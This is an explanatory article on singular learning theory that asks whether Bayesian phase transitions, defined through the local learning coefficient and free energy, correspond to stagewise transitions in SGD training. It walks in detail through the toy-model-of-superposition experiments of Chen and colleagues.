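# Do the Bayesian phase transitions of singular learning theory carry over to training by stochastic gradient descent?

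## Transitions in the Bayesian posterior and transitions in training

Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators, describes Bayesian learning in models where many different parameter settings produce the same predictions. Neural networks are among these models. According to the theory, as a Bayesian learner receives more data, the probability it assigns to parameter settings can move abruptly from one region of the parameter space to another. Researchers call this a phase transition, by analogy with physics.

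Almost nobody trains neural networks by Bayesian inference, because it takes too much computation. Engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters in small repeated steps, each of which lowers the error on a random batch of the training data. During training, the error can stay level for a long time and then drop suddenly, a pattern usually called *stagewise learning*. Because these drops resemble Bayesian phase transitions, a number of researchers have used the Bayesian theory to interpret them. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only "conjecturally related" to stagewise learning under SGD. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who works on applying the theory to neural networks, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory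 with Daniel Murfet* that moving from the Bayesian process to SGD is "not a theoretically justified step".

### Loss, prior and posterior

A model has a list of d adjustable numbers, its parameters, written w. For each w it assigns a probability p(x|w) to every possible data point x. Given n data points, the training loss is the average negative log probability,

Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ|w),

so a low loss means that the model found the data likely. Squared error and cross-entropy, the two commonest measures of error in machine learning, both have this form. The population loss L(w) is the same average over everything the data source could produce, in place of the n points that it happened to produce. A critical point of the loss is a parameter at which its gradient is zero. It may be a local minimum, a maximum, or a saddle, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

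A Bayesian learner starts from a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over parameters that expresses what seems plausible before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

p(w | data) = φ(w) exp(−n Lₙ(w)) / Zₙ,

where Zₙ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The sample size n multiplies the loss in the exponent. If one parameter has a loss 0.01 higher than another, its posterior density is lower by a factor of about 2.7 at n = 100 and by a factor of about 22,000 at n = 1,000, other things being equal.

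In models such as linear regression, the posterior narrows around the best parameter and looks more and more Gaussian with more data. Statisticians call these models regular, which means that different parameters give different probability distributions and every small change of the parameters changes the distribution at a nonzero rate. Neural networks meet neither condition. Doubling the weights into a rectified linear unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. Murfet regards this kind of symmetry as uninteresting because it exists everywhere in the parameter space. The theory becomes interesting because solutions differ in how freely their parameters can vary without changing the function. For example, a unit whose outgoing weight is zero can have any incoming weights, so a network that leaves such a unit idle has more freedom than one that uses every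 unit.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory measures this slack by volume. Take a local minimum w₀ of the population loss and a small ball around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w₀) by less than ε. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted a result of Watanabe's to define two numbers by the way in which this volume shrinks as ε goes to zero:

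V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and the positive integer m is the multiplicity. When m = 1, the logarithm disappears and V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ. When λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly as ε decreases, so many parameters near w₀ do almost as well as w₀.

For a model with one parameter w, an excess loss of w² stays below ε when |w| < ε^(1/2). This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, the condition becomes |w| < ε^(1/4), the length is 2ε^(1/4), and λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the first interval has length 0.02 and the second 0.2. The second minimum is more degenerate, meaning that the loss around it is flatter than quadratic.

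With d parameters and an excess loss that is a sum of d squares, the parameters with excess loss below ε fill a ball of radius ε^(1/2), whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). Every regular model therefore has λ = d/2. If there are ten parameters but only eight of them enter as squares, then λ = 4, because the two free directions add nothing to λ. Halving the number of squares works when the loss has this simple form, but it fails at more complicated points. For example, on the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the excess loss w₁²w₂² vanishes on both axes, which cross at the origin. The area on which it stays below ε is 4ε^(1/2)(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so around the origin λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Around any other point of the axes, λ is also 1/2 but m = 1. The low-loss area near the crossing is therefore larger, by a factor that grows like log(1/ε). *Langevin dynamics along the zero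 set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) uses λ and m to order all minima of equal loss. The point with the lower λ counts as more singular, and where two points have the same λ, the one with the larger m does.

For a general loss, the calculation needs Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry. Watanabe (2022) explains the method in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*. The theorem supplies new coordinates u in which the excess loss is a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) and so on. The change of coordinates, together with the prior, multiplies the volume element by u₁^(h₁) · u₂^(h₂) and so on. Then λ is the smallest of the ratios (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. For w² the only ratio is (0 + 1)/2, and for w⁴ it is (0 + 1)/4, as before. If several coordinate patches are needed, λ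 is the smallest ratio over all patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates that attain it in any one patch.

Lau and colleagues interpret λ as a measure of complexity, because specifying a parameter precisely enough to halve its excess loss takes about λ more bits. A solution with low λ is simple in this sense, however many parameters the network has. Lau and colleagues also prove that λ, unlike measures based on curvature, stays the same under a smooth, invertible change of the parameters. Unlike d/2, λ depends on the data distribution as well as the architecture.

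### Free energy and the critical sample size

Watanabe's central theorem connects this geometry with the posterior. The constant Zₙ in Bayes' rule, also known as the marginal likelihood, is the integral of φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)) over all parameters. The free energy is Fₙ = −log Zₙ, and as n grows

Fₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded,

where w₀ is a parameter of least population loss and λ and m belong to the most singular such parameter.

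The logarithms come from the volume law. Taking the factor exp(−nLₙ(w₀)) out of the integral leaves roughly the integral of exp(−n × excess loss). Parameters whose excess loss is well above 1/n contribute almost nothing, while those below 1/n contribute their full volume. The integral is therefore about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), and minus the logarithm of this is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n. The rigorous proof needs the resolution theorem again to handle the random difference between the training loss and the population loss, which is hard to control at the degenerate points.

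The theorem requires the loss to be an analytic function of the parameters (one that equals a convergent power series near every point) and the parameters to range over a bounded, closed set. It also requires that the log probability ratio between the best parameter and any other not fluctuate too much compared with its average. This last condition holds automatically if some parameter reproduces the data source exactly. Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable this assumption is for experiments on real data.

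Under the theorem's conditions, the same λ also helps determine the average loss of the Bayesian prediction on new data, which is L(w₀) + λ/n to leading order. Extending the Bayesian theory to SGD would therefore be useful even to someone with no interest in sudden transitions, because it might help explain why trained networks do well on unseen data.

Nothing so far involves a jump. Jumps appear when one applies the formula separately to different parts of the parameter space, as Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, do in building on Watanabe's work. They cover the space with finitely many regions, each of which contains in its interior a point that minimises the population loss on that region. They call the regions phases. Each phase A has its own loss L_A, its own coefficient λ_A and its own free energy,

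F_A ≈ n L_A + λ_A log n + c_A.

The term c_A contains everything else: the phase's prior weight, the bounded random term, and the log log n term. The log log n term is not strictly constant, but it grows only from 1.9 to 2.6 as n goes from a thousand to a million. Chen and colleagues also use the population loss instead of the training loss to compare phases, so that the result does not depend on the particular draw of the data.

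The share of the posterior that belongs to phase A is exp(−F_A) divided by the sum of the same expression over all phases. A difference of 3 in free energy thus means odds of about twenty to one, and as n grows nearly all of the probability usually sits in the phase with the lowest free energy. Consider two phases, A and B, where B has the lower loss, and write ΔL = L_B − L_A, Δλ = λ_B − λ_A and Δc = c_B − c_A. The two have equal free energy when

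n ΔL + Δλ log n + Δc = 0.

This is the crossing condition, and a sample size that satisfies it is a critical sample size. Chen and colleagues say that a Bayesian transition from A to B takes place at a critical sample size if A has more posterior probability than B just below that size and less just above it.

Suppose first that Δc = 0. The condition becomes n / log n = −Δλ/ΔL. Since ΔL is negative, the right-hand side is positive only if Δλ is positive, so B, the phase with lower loss, can overtake A only if its λ is higher. Otherwise nΔL + Δλ log n is negative at every n above 1, and B has been ahead all along. When Δλ is positive and the ratio −Δλ/ΔL is larger than about 2.7, there is exactly one solution above n = 3, because n / log n increases from there on. (A second solution lies just above n = 1, where the formula has no meaning.) For example, if ΔL = −0.01 and Δλ = 1, the critical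 sample size is about 647. The simpler phase has more of the posterior below that size, and the more accurate phase has more above it.

The constant term changes the critical sample size and can eliminate the transition. With the same ΔL and Δλ, a Δc of 1 raises the critical size to about 764, and a Δc of −1 lowers it to about 527. If Δc is below roughly −3.6, phase B has the larger share of the posterior at every sample size, so there is no transition even though B has the higher λ. If B instead has lower loss, lower λ and a lower constant, all three terms are negative and B again has the larger share at every n. Because no Bayesian transition from A to B is possible in that case, it is the clearest test of whether the steps in a training run correspond to Bayesian transitions.

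A transition can still occur when the new phase has a lower λ. With ΔL = −0.01, Δλ = −1 and Δc = 3, the crossing condition has a solution near n = 17, where the posterior moves to a phase that is both more accurate and simpler. A transition can also occur between two phases of equal loss. The condition is then Δλ log n + Δc = 0, and the phase with the lower λ takes over at n = exp(−Δc/Δλ), provided that it has the higher constant. Both cases depend entirely on the constants, which are the terms the theory gives the least information about.

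All of these calculations apply the free energy formula at a finite n, whereas the theorem describes the limit as n grows without bound. Chen and colleagues call this a "fundamental tension" and think that pure theory may not be able to resolve it for a given system. Murfet likewise says that, even in toy models, nobody knows the lower-order terms of the expansion well enough to rule out that they disrupt the expected transitions. A predicted critical size of 17 therefore deserves little trust, but one in the hundreds is reasonable to test by experiment.

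The definition of a Bayesian transition is also weaker than it may sound. It requires only that A and B change places in the ranking of phases. A third phase may hold nearly all of the probability the whole time. Chen and colleagues distinguish this local transition from a global one, in which A dominates the posterior before the critical size and B dominates it afterwards, and "transition" in their paper generally means the local kind. (Posteriors can also jump when one varies the prior or the data source at fixed n, as Watanabe notes for mixture models. Those transitions have no direct counterpart in a single training run.)

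### Gradient descent and Langevin dynamics

Training by SGD begins at a random parameter. At each step the algorithm draws a batch of training data, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch, and moves a short distance against it:

w ← w − η ∇L_batch(w),

where η is the learning rate. Because the batch is only a sample, its gradient differs from that of the full training loss by a random error, the minibatch noise. The size of this noise depends on where w is, and it is larger in some directions than in others. No prior appears in the procedure, and neither does a distribution over parameters. One run yields one path.

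Langevin dynamics is the closest relative of SGD with an exact Bayesian interpretation. In continuous time it follows the equation

dX = −β ∇V(X) dt + √2 dB,

where V is a loss, β a positive number and B Brownian motion, which is random jitter of equal strength in every direction. The equilibrium distribution of this process has a density proportional to exp(−βV). Put the training loss in place of V and set β = n, and the process settles, if it runs long enough, into the Bayesian posterior with a flat prior. A term for the pull of the prior takes care of other priors. Larsson observes that SGD would fit the equation, with learning rate 1/β, if its noise were of equal strength in all directions. Real minibatch noise is not, and that is why the equilibrium result does not transfer to SGD as it stands.

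Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is a practical version of Langevin dynamics that uses gradients from batches, as SGD does, and adds Gaussian noise at each step. Statisticians use it to draw approximate samples from posteriors when exact methods would take too much computation.

Among those samples are the ones from which researchers estimate λ. They cannot calculate the coefficient for a large network by algebra, and they cannot measure volumes in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead sample parameters near a point w₀ from the distribution

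p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) |w − w₀|² ),

and compute

λ̂(w₀) = nβ [ E Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w₀) ].

Here n is the number of training samples, Lₙ is the training loss, E is the average over the sampled parameters, and γ sets how strongly the samples are pulled toward w₀. Lau and colleagues set the inverse temperature β to 1/log n. Raising the likelihood to the power β gives a tempered posterior. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (Plummer, 2026) describes tempered posteriors as a family that runs from the prior, as β goes to 0, to the ordinary posterior at β = 1. Because n and β occur only as a product, tempering acts much like reducing the sample size. With n = 1,000 and β = 1/log n, the loss has the same weight as it would with about 145 samples at β = 1.

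The estimate is the average rise in the loss when the parameters are randomly perturbed around w₀, multiplied by nβ. The volume law explains why this should equal λ. If the volume of parameters with excess loss below ε grows like ε^λ, the density of volume at excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The tempered posterior multiplies this density by exp(−nβε), so the excess loss follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. The one-parameter examples agree with this. The average of w² is 1/(2nβ) under a density proportional to exp(−nβw²), and the average of w⁴ is 1/(4nβ) under a density proportional to exp(−nβw⁴). The choice β = 1/log n goes back to *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), in which Watanabe proved that the average of nLₙ at a temperature of this kind has the same leading terms as the free energy.

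SGLD supplies the samples. Each step changes w by

Δw = (η/2) [ (βn/b) Σ ∇log p(yᵢ|xᵢ, w) + γ(w₀ − w) ] + Gaussian noise of variance η,

where the sum runs over a batch of b training examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct output yᵢ, and η is the step size. One averages the loss over the steps after an initial stretch, which one discards. The cost per sample is about that of an ordinary training step.

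In practice, the definition's conditions are often not strictly met. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), w₀ must be a local minimum of the population loss, and no nearby point of equal loss may be more degenerate. A parameter in the middle of a training run need not meet these conditions. Lau and colleagues prove that their localised average tracks the free energy of the spring-bound posterior, but it is a conjecture that the coefficient in that free energy equals λ. Users also depart from the inverse temperature in the proof, since *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) reports that the sampler behaves better at other values. How far one can trust the resulting numbers is an empirical question, to be considered with the measurements on training runs.

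Even when accurate, λ̂ describes only the loss around one parameter, so it is defined at a point SGD has reached whether or not the posterior ever puts much probability there. Seeing λ̂ rise and fall during training is therefore not enough to establish a Bayesian transition. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses the theory locally, treating the neighbourhood of each point on a training path as its own small Bayesian model and studying the network through it.

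### Training transitions, and why steps are not samples

Chen and colleagues call the counterpart in training a dynamical transition. A training run makes a dynamical transition from A to B if it is near the critical point of A at one time and near that of B at a later time, without coming near any other critical point in between. The gradient is small near a critical point and progress is slow, so the loss usually plateaus before the transition and drops during it.

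The loss curve is only a rough guide to such events. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, warns that a sudden change in a summary measure such as test loss does not imply an abrupt change in any single component. Conversely, Murfet notes that one part of a large network may be stuck at a critical point of its own while the total loss falls smoothly because other parts are still learning.

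Training plateaus and Bayesian phases can also differ in the kind of critical point involved. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, a familiar account of plateaus, the run passes from near one saddle to near the next, with a lower loss each time. But the Bayesian phases of Chen and colleagues are regions whose central point minimises the loss on the region. A saddle cannot be such a point, because parameters with lower loss lie arbitrarily close to it. The free energy formula for phases therefore applies to plateaus at local minima, including flat families of minima that an SGD run can slide along and out of, but it gives no free energy to compare for a plateau at a true saddle.

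The number of training steps t and the sample size n both loosely measure how much experience the learner has had, but they enter the mathematics differently, so t cannot simply stand in for n. In ordinary training the data set is fixed. With 1,000 training examples and batches of 20, a run of 5,000 steps goes through every example 100 times, but n stays at 1,000. The loss function also stays the same, and only w moves. The Bayesian posterior is a distribution over w rather than a single position. Each new sample changes the function in its exponent and increases the weight of the loss relative to volume. The posterior at n + 1 depends only on the data and the prior, not on any path from the posterior at n.

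The posterior can shift its weight between distant regions of parameter space, since only their free energies matter, while SGD has to move through the space between them and can encounter a ridge of high loss. A training run can also leave a plateau at a fixed n because it has had enough time to find a way down, without any change in which phase has the lower free energy. Training on a stream of fresh, never-repeated data brings t and n closer, since the number of samples seen then grows with t. Even so, SGD takes one gradient from each batch, whereas the posterior weighs all the data together at every n. Murfet told Filan that the relation between n and training is unclear. Singular learning theory concerns large samples and the population loss, while Larsson's analysis of Langevin dynamics concerns small learning rates and the loss on a fixed sample, and he leaves a rigorous connection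 between them as an open problem.

### Five claims

People who say that the phase transitions of singular learning theory carry over to training may be making any of five different claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

Under the *shared phases* hypothesis, the regions where the posterior concentrates at various sample sizes are the regions around the critical points where training runs slow down. The hypothesis is only about where these regions are, so it could be true even if SGD visited them in an order unrelated to the posterior. Chen and colleagues give a general reason to expect it, which is that the posterior and the paths of gradient descent both depend on the critical points of the same loss.

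Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that every training transition from one phase to another has a Bayesian transition between the same two phases, in the same direction, at some sample size. By the crossing condition, the hypothesis fails for any training transition that lowers the loss, λ and the constant together. It requires only a local transition, so a run could satisfy it by moving between two phases that never hold more than a small fraction of the posterior.

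When a run makes several transitions, they come in the same order as their critical sample sizes. If a run goes from A to B to C and the constants are equal, the second transition must therefore add more λ per unit of loss reduction than the first. If it adds less, B does not have the lowest free energy at any n, and the bulk of the posterior moves directly from A to C. SGD may still stay near B for a while.

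Chen and colleagues do not expect the converse, that every Bayesian transition shows up in training. They write that there is no necessary relation between the two kinds of transition, and that SGD may fail to reproduce a Bayesian one if the two regions are far apart or separated by a high barrier.

The *same end states* claim is that finished networks are distributed like samples from the posterior. If it holds and one trains many networks from different random starting points, the proportion that ends in each phase matches that phase's share of the posterior at the training set's size n. The claim covers only where training ends. The long-run distribution of Langevin dynamics, for example, is the posterior, but the order in which a particular run passes through the phases depends on where it starts and on the barriers it has to cross. Murfet says that one would have to believe a version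 of this claim before applying the theory's results on generalisation to trained networks, and that he does not know whether it is true.

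## A direct comparison in the toy model of superposition

The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis grew out of an experiment on a network with 18 parameters. Chen and colleagues could write an explicit formula for the network's population loss, find critical points by algebra, sample the posterior at many values of n, and then train the same network by SGD. For a large network, only the SGD training is practical.

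### The network and its polygons

The toy model of superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, compresses its input and then tries to restore it. In the version that matters here, the input is a list of six numbers, called features, and the network has to pass it through a layer of only two numbers. "Superposition" means storing more features than the layer has dimensions. The network computes

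f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W is a matrix with two rows and six columns, b is a list of six biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that belongs to one feature. The data are as sparse as possible. To produce an input, one picks a feature at random, gives it a value μ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and sets the other five to zero. The loss is the average squared distance between the input and the output.

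When feature i has the value μ, the network's output for feature j is ReLU(μ Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ), which should equal μ if j = i and zero otherwise. If two arrows are at least 90 degrees apart, their product is zero or negative, and ReLU removes the interference between them. At most four arrows in a plane can all be at least 90 degrees apart. Four arrows of length 1 at right angles, with zero biases, reproduce four features perfectly, and the network outputs zero for the other two. Each neglected feature adds 1/18 to the loss, because one input in six uses it and the average of μ² is 1/3. This configuration, the 4-gon, therefore has a loss of 1/9, or about 0.111.

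A fifth arrow causes interference. In the 5-gon, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, and each arrow has length 1.17 and a bias of −0.28. When a feature has the value μ, each of its two neighbours outputs ReLU(0.42μ − 0.28), which is above zero only when μ exceeds about 2/3. The negative bias suppresses most of the interference but causes some error in the feature's own output. The 6-gon has longer arrows, larger negative biases and no neglected feature, and it has the lowest loss of all the critical points that Chen and colleagues found.

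Some critical points are variants of these polygons, which the paper marks with plus and minus signs. Each plus means that the network outputs a constant 1/12 for a neglected feature, instead of zero. Since that feature averages 1/12 over all inputs, this is the best guess available without an arrow, and it lowers the loss by 1/144. Each minus, which occurs only with 4-gons, means that one of the four corners has a bias so negative that its output is always zero. The 4⁺⁺⁻-gon, for example, reproduces three features, always outputs zero for a fourth, and outputs 1/12 for the other two. With up to two pluses and up to four minuses, there are fifteen kinds of 4-gon. The 5-gon, the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon bring the total to 18 families. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete.

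They could derive λ exactly for three of the 18 by counting directions. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, so at most 17 of the 18 parameter directions can matter. At the 6-gon all 17 do, which gives λ = 17/2. At the 5-gon the sixth feature's bias can be any negative number and its arrow can vary within a small disc without changing the loss. Three more directions therefore don't matter, so λ = 14/2. At the 5⁺-gon these three directions matter again, so λ = 17/2.

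| Polygon | Loss | λ | Prior term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 7 | 3.62417 |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 3.62764 |
| 6-gon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.37767 |

The prior term approximates the constant c in the free energy. Chen and colleagues assume that c comes mainly from minus the logarithm of the prior density at w. The experiment uses a standard normal prior, so this quantity is half the squared length of w plus a number that is the same for every polygon. The 6-gon has more and longer arrows, so its prior term is larger, which raises its free energy.

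The free energy theorem does not strictly apply at the 4-gons because the loss is not analytic there. The loss's second derivatives depend on the direction of approach. Chen and colleagues estimate λ for the 4-gons in the six-feature model because they have no exact value.

### The switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon in the posterior

The three exact values allow a numerical prediction. Going from the 5-gon to the 6-gon changes the loss by ΔL = 0.04819 − 0.06874 = −0.02055, the coefficient by Δλ = 8.5 − 7 = 1.5, and the constant by Δc = 6.37767 − 3.62417 = 2.7535. The two phases have equal free energy when

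−0.02055 n + 1.5 log n + 2.7535 = 0,

and the nearest whole number that solves this is n = 601. By the same formula, the 5-gon has about six times as much of the posterior as the 6-gon at n = 500, and the 6-gon has about six times as much as the 5-gon at n = 700.

To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues drew samples with the No-U-Turn Sampler, which explores a distribution by simulating a particle moving over it. For each n they generated ten data sets. On each data set they ran six chains from random starting points, discarded the first 500 iterations of each chain, ran 5,000 more and kept every tenth, which gave 3,000 samples per data set. They sorted the samples by the number of corners in the outline of the six arrows and by the number of positive biases. The 5-gon made up the largest share of the samples up to about n = 600, and the 6-gon did from about n = 700. They also inspected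 clusters of similar samples at n = 500 and n = 700 to check that the sorting reflected real polygons.

In this model, then, the formula for large n still works at a few hundred samples. The agreement is less precise than it looks from the figure of 601, because without the constant term the equation gives about 445. The prior term, which is only an approximation, therefore raises the predicted size by a third. Chen and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison for n below 400, because the posterior is then so spread out that many samples do not resemble any polygon, and 4-gons with dead corners, which the sorting does not distinguish, begin to matter.

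They repeated the sampling with fewer features. With four features, the 4-gon has zero loss, and it dominated at every n, as the theory requires. With five features, the posterior switched from the 4-gon to the 5-gon. The 4⁺-gon has a lower loss than the 4-gon in that model (0.05667 against 0.06667), but it never dominated in the samples, as the formula predicts.

The paper's text leaves unclear whether the sampler in the six-feature experiment used the same loss as the calculations. The paper defines the model's likelihood as proportional to exp(−½|x − f(x)|²), and the appendix on sampling refers to this version, but the loss in the calculations is the average of |x − f(x)|² without the ½. This matters because halving the loss has the same effect as halving n. If the sampler used the ½, ΔL should be −0.010275, and the equation gives a critical size of about 1,317 instead of 601. The simplest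 explanation for the observed switch at 600 to 700 is that the code left out the ½, as the calculation did. Otherwise the constant would have to be about −3 instead of 2.75, and the agreement would be a coincidence. In either case the posterior moves from a simpler polygon to a more accurate one as n grows, but the data confirm the formula's location for the switch only if the sampler left out the ½.

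### What SGD did

To study training, Chen and colleagues fixed a data set of n = 1,000 samples and ran SGD with a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. In one set of experiments, the network began at a 4-gon with a little random noise added to the parameters, and each run went through the data 4,500 times, or 225,000 steps. They chose this starting point so that runs would pass through high-loss critical points early, making transitions easier to see. Of the runs from 30 random seeds, seven made a transition, and the appendix shows all seven. In the other set, they started 400 runs from posterior samples at n = 100 and trained each for 5,000 passes through the data.

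The loss curves were flat for long stretches, and the plateaus lay at the loss values of the catalogued polygons. Chen and colleagues list four sequences of transitions:

- 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻
- 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻
- 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ → 4
- 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 → 5⁺

In all six transitions between 4-gons, the network learns to reproduce one more feature and gives up one constant output, which lowers the loss by 1/18 − 1/144, or about 0.049. The network adds a fifth arrow in the step from 4⁺ to 5, and in the step from 5 to 5⁺ it only replaces a zero output with the constant 1/12.

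This is good evidence for shared phases, at least in this network. The polygons that hold the posterior's mass at moderate n are among the points where SGD slows down, and they can be identified algebraically without reference to the posterior or SGD. The evidence is somewhat weaker because neither set of experiments started from ordinary random weights. A run that starts at a 4-gon will tend to stay near 4-gons for a while, and a run that starts at a posterior sample starts where the posterior already has mass. A run's later move to a different polygon, such as the step from 4⁺ to 5, is therefore more informative than its first plateau.

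Chen and colleagues also estimated λ along the runs, using the SGLD method of Lau and colleagues. The estimate rose at every transition while the loss fell. Some estimates at the most degenerate points were negative, although the true λ cannot be. This can happen when the sampler starts on a high plateau and moves into a phase with lower loss, so that the sampled parameters have a lower average loss than the starting point. Smaller sampling steps reduce the problem, but one cannot choose the step size in advance for each plateau a run may reach, so Chen and colleagues used a single setting throughout.

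For the catalogue, Chen and colleagues chose a step size for each group of polygons and discarded any chain with more than 5 per cent of its samples below the starting loss. Their estimates were 7.7 for the 5-gon, 9.9 for the 5⁺-gon and 9.0 for the 6-gon, compared with exact values of 7, 8.5 and 8.5. The method correctly ranks the 5-gon lowest but gives different estimates for the other two polygons, whose exact values are equal. Its errors are as large as some of the differences on which the comparison with the posterior depends.

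### Looking for the antecedents

To check whether the eight training transitions have Bayesian antecedents, Chen and colleagues drew the free energy curves for each pair of phases and looked for a crossing. The table below instead gives solutions of the crossing condition, calculated from their losses and prior terms, the exact λ for the 5-gon and 5⁺-gon, and their estimates of λ for the 4-gons.

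| Training transition | Loss | Change in λ | Critical sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ | 0.264 → 0.215 | 0.20 | 23 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 0.215 → 0.167 | 0.90 | 94 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 0.271 → 0.222 | 0.07 | 14 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ | 0.208 → 0.160 | 0.80 | 82 |
| 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 0.160 → 0.111 | 1.90 | 222 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ | 0.153 → 0.104 | 1.66 | 190 |
| 4⁺ → 5 | 0.104 → 0.069 | 1.24 | 237 |
| 5 → 5⁺ | 0.069 → 0.062 | 1.50 | 1,590 |

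Every row has a solution, so by these numbers every transition has an antecedent. But Chen and colleagues call two of them inconclusive, 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ and 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻. For these two, the changes in λ are 0.20 and 0.07, while the estimates of λ have standard deviations between 0.76 and 1.00, so even the sign of each change is unknown. The predicted sample sizes, 23 and 14, are also far too small for a formula that holds in the limit of large n.

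At such small sample sizes, the constants matter as much as λ. In the transition from 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ to 4⁻⁻ at n = 14, the λ term contributes about 0.2 to the free energy difference and the prior term contributes 0.5. The prior terms for 4-gons with dead corners are only lower bounds, because the biases of dead corners can be arbitrarily negative. Larger critical sizes are less sensitive only in relative terms. For 4⁺ → 5, Chen and colleagues use Δλ = 2 in the text and get a critical size of about 380, or 327 without the constant. The same equation gives 237 if Δλ is instead 1.24, the difference between the exact λ of the 5-gon and their estimate for the 4⁺-gon. The Bayesian antecedent exists with either value of Δλ, but its location is uncertain by more than a hundred samples.

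The rise of λ in every training transition is only weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the test had little chance of refuting it. A transition in training lowers the loss, so the hypothesis would most obviously fail if λ fell too. But in this network a lower loss almost always goes with a higher λ. The 18 families form 153 pairs, and in 151 of them the member with the lower loss has the higher estimated λ. The exceptions are 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ with 4⁻⁻, and the 5⁺-gon with the 6-gon, whose exact λ are equal. SGD could therefore have moved to lower-loss families in almost any order and λ would still have risen.

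A rise in complexity during training is also not specific to the Bayesian account. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on deep linear networks (networks with no nonlinear step between layers), where gradient descent tends to move from simpler to more complex solutions as the loss falls. They also cite a proof of similar behaviour for SGD on a class of nonlinear problems. Neither line of work relies on a posterior. The Bayesian theory adds a general definition of complexity and predicts which trade-offs between loss and λ occur at which n.

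That extra prediction gives a sharper test for sequences of transitions. With equal constants, each later transition has to add more λ per unit of loss reduction than the one before. On a plot of the phases with λ on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical axis, a path that follows Bayesian transitions in order of sample size therefore goes down and to the right, and gets less steep with each step. A path that became steeper would mean that SGD made the transitions in an order that cannot occur in the posterior.

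All three sequences with more than one step follow this rule. The slopes are −0.25 and then −0.05 for the sequence that starts at 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻, and −0.06 and then −0.03 for the one that starts at 4⁺⁺⁻⁻. The longest sequence only just follows it. Its first two slopes are −0.0292 and −0.0286, and they would be equal if λ for the 4⁺-gon were 5.78 instead of the estimated 5.76, which has a standard deviation of 1.53. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is least obvious here. Including the constants moves the two critical sample sizes from 177 and 182 to 190 and 237, but the gap is still small compared with the uncertainty. Three sequences, one of them this close, only weakly support the claim that training transitions happen in the order of their critical sample sizes.

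The comparison is also limited because the antecedents in the table are all calculated, and the posterior samples do not confirm any of them. Seven of the eight have critical sizes below 400, where Chen and colleagues do not trust their sorting of the samples, and the sorting ignores dead corners, which occur in six of the eight. The eighth, 5 → 5⁺, lies beyond the range of their plot. It is the only one for which both λ values are exact, and it shows that two phases near the bottom of the ranking can change places without affecting the posterior as a whole. At n = 1,590, where the 5⁺-gon overtakes the 5-gon, the formula gives the 6-gon more than a hundred million times as much of the posterior as either.

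### The transition that SGD did not make

Chen and colleagues confirmed only one transition by sampling, from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, and it is missing from the training runs. At n = 1,000, the size of the training set, the 6-gon's share of the posterior is about 1,700 times the 5-gon's by the formula. The 6-gon also dominates the samples, followed by the 5-gon and then the 5⁺-gon. But no transition in the list leads to the 6-gon, and the longest sequence ends at the 5⁺-gon.

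Chen and colleagues cite this case when they name distance and barriers as obstacles to the converse of their hypothesis. They add that the transition from 5 to 6 may occur in SGD, but with a low probability at each training step. Their calculations support the barrier explanation for runs that have reached the 5⁺-gon. The loss there curves upward in every direction except rotation, so gradient descent cannot leave without noise to push it over the surrounding ridge. The theory of SGD's long-run behaviour addresses how long that takes.

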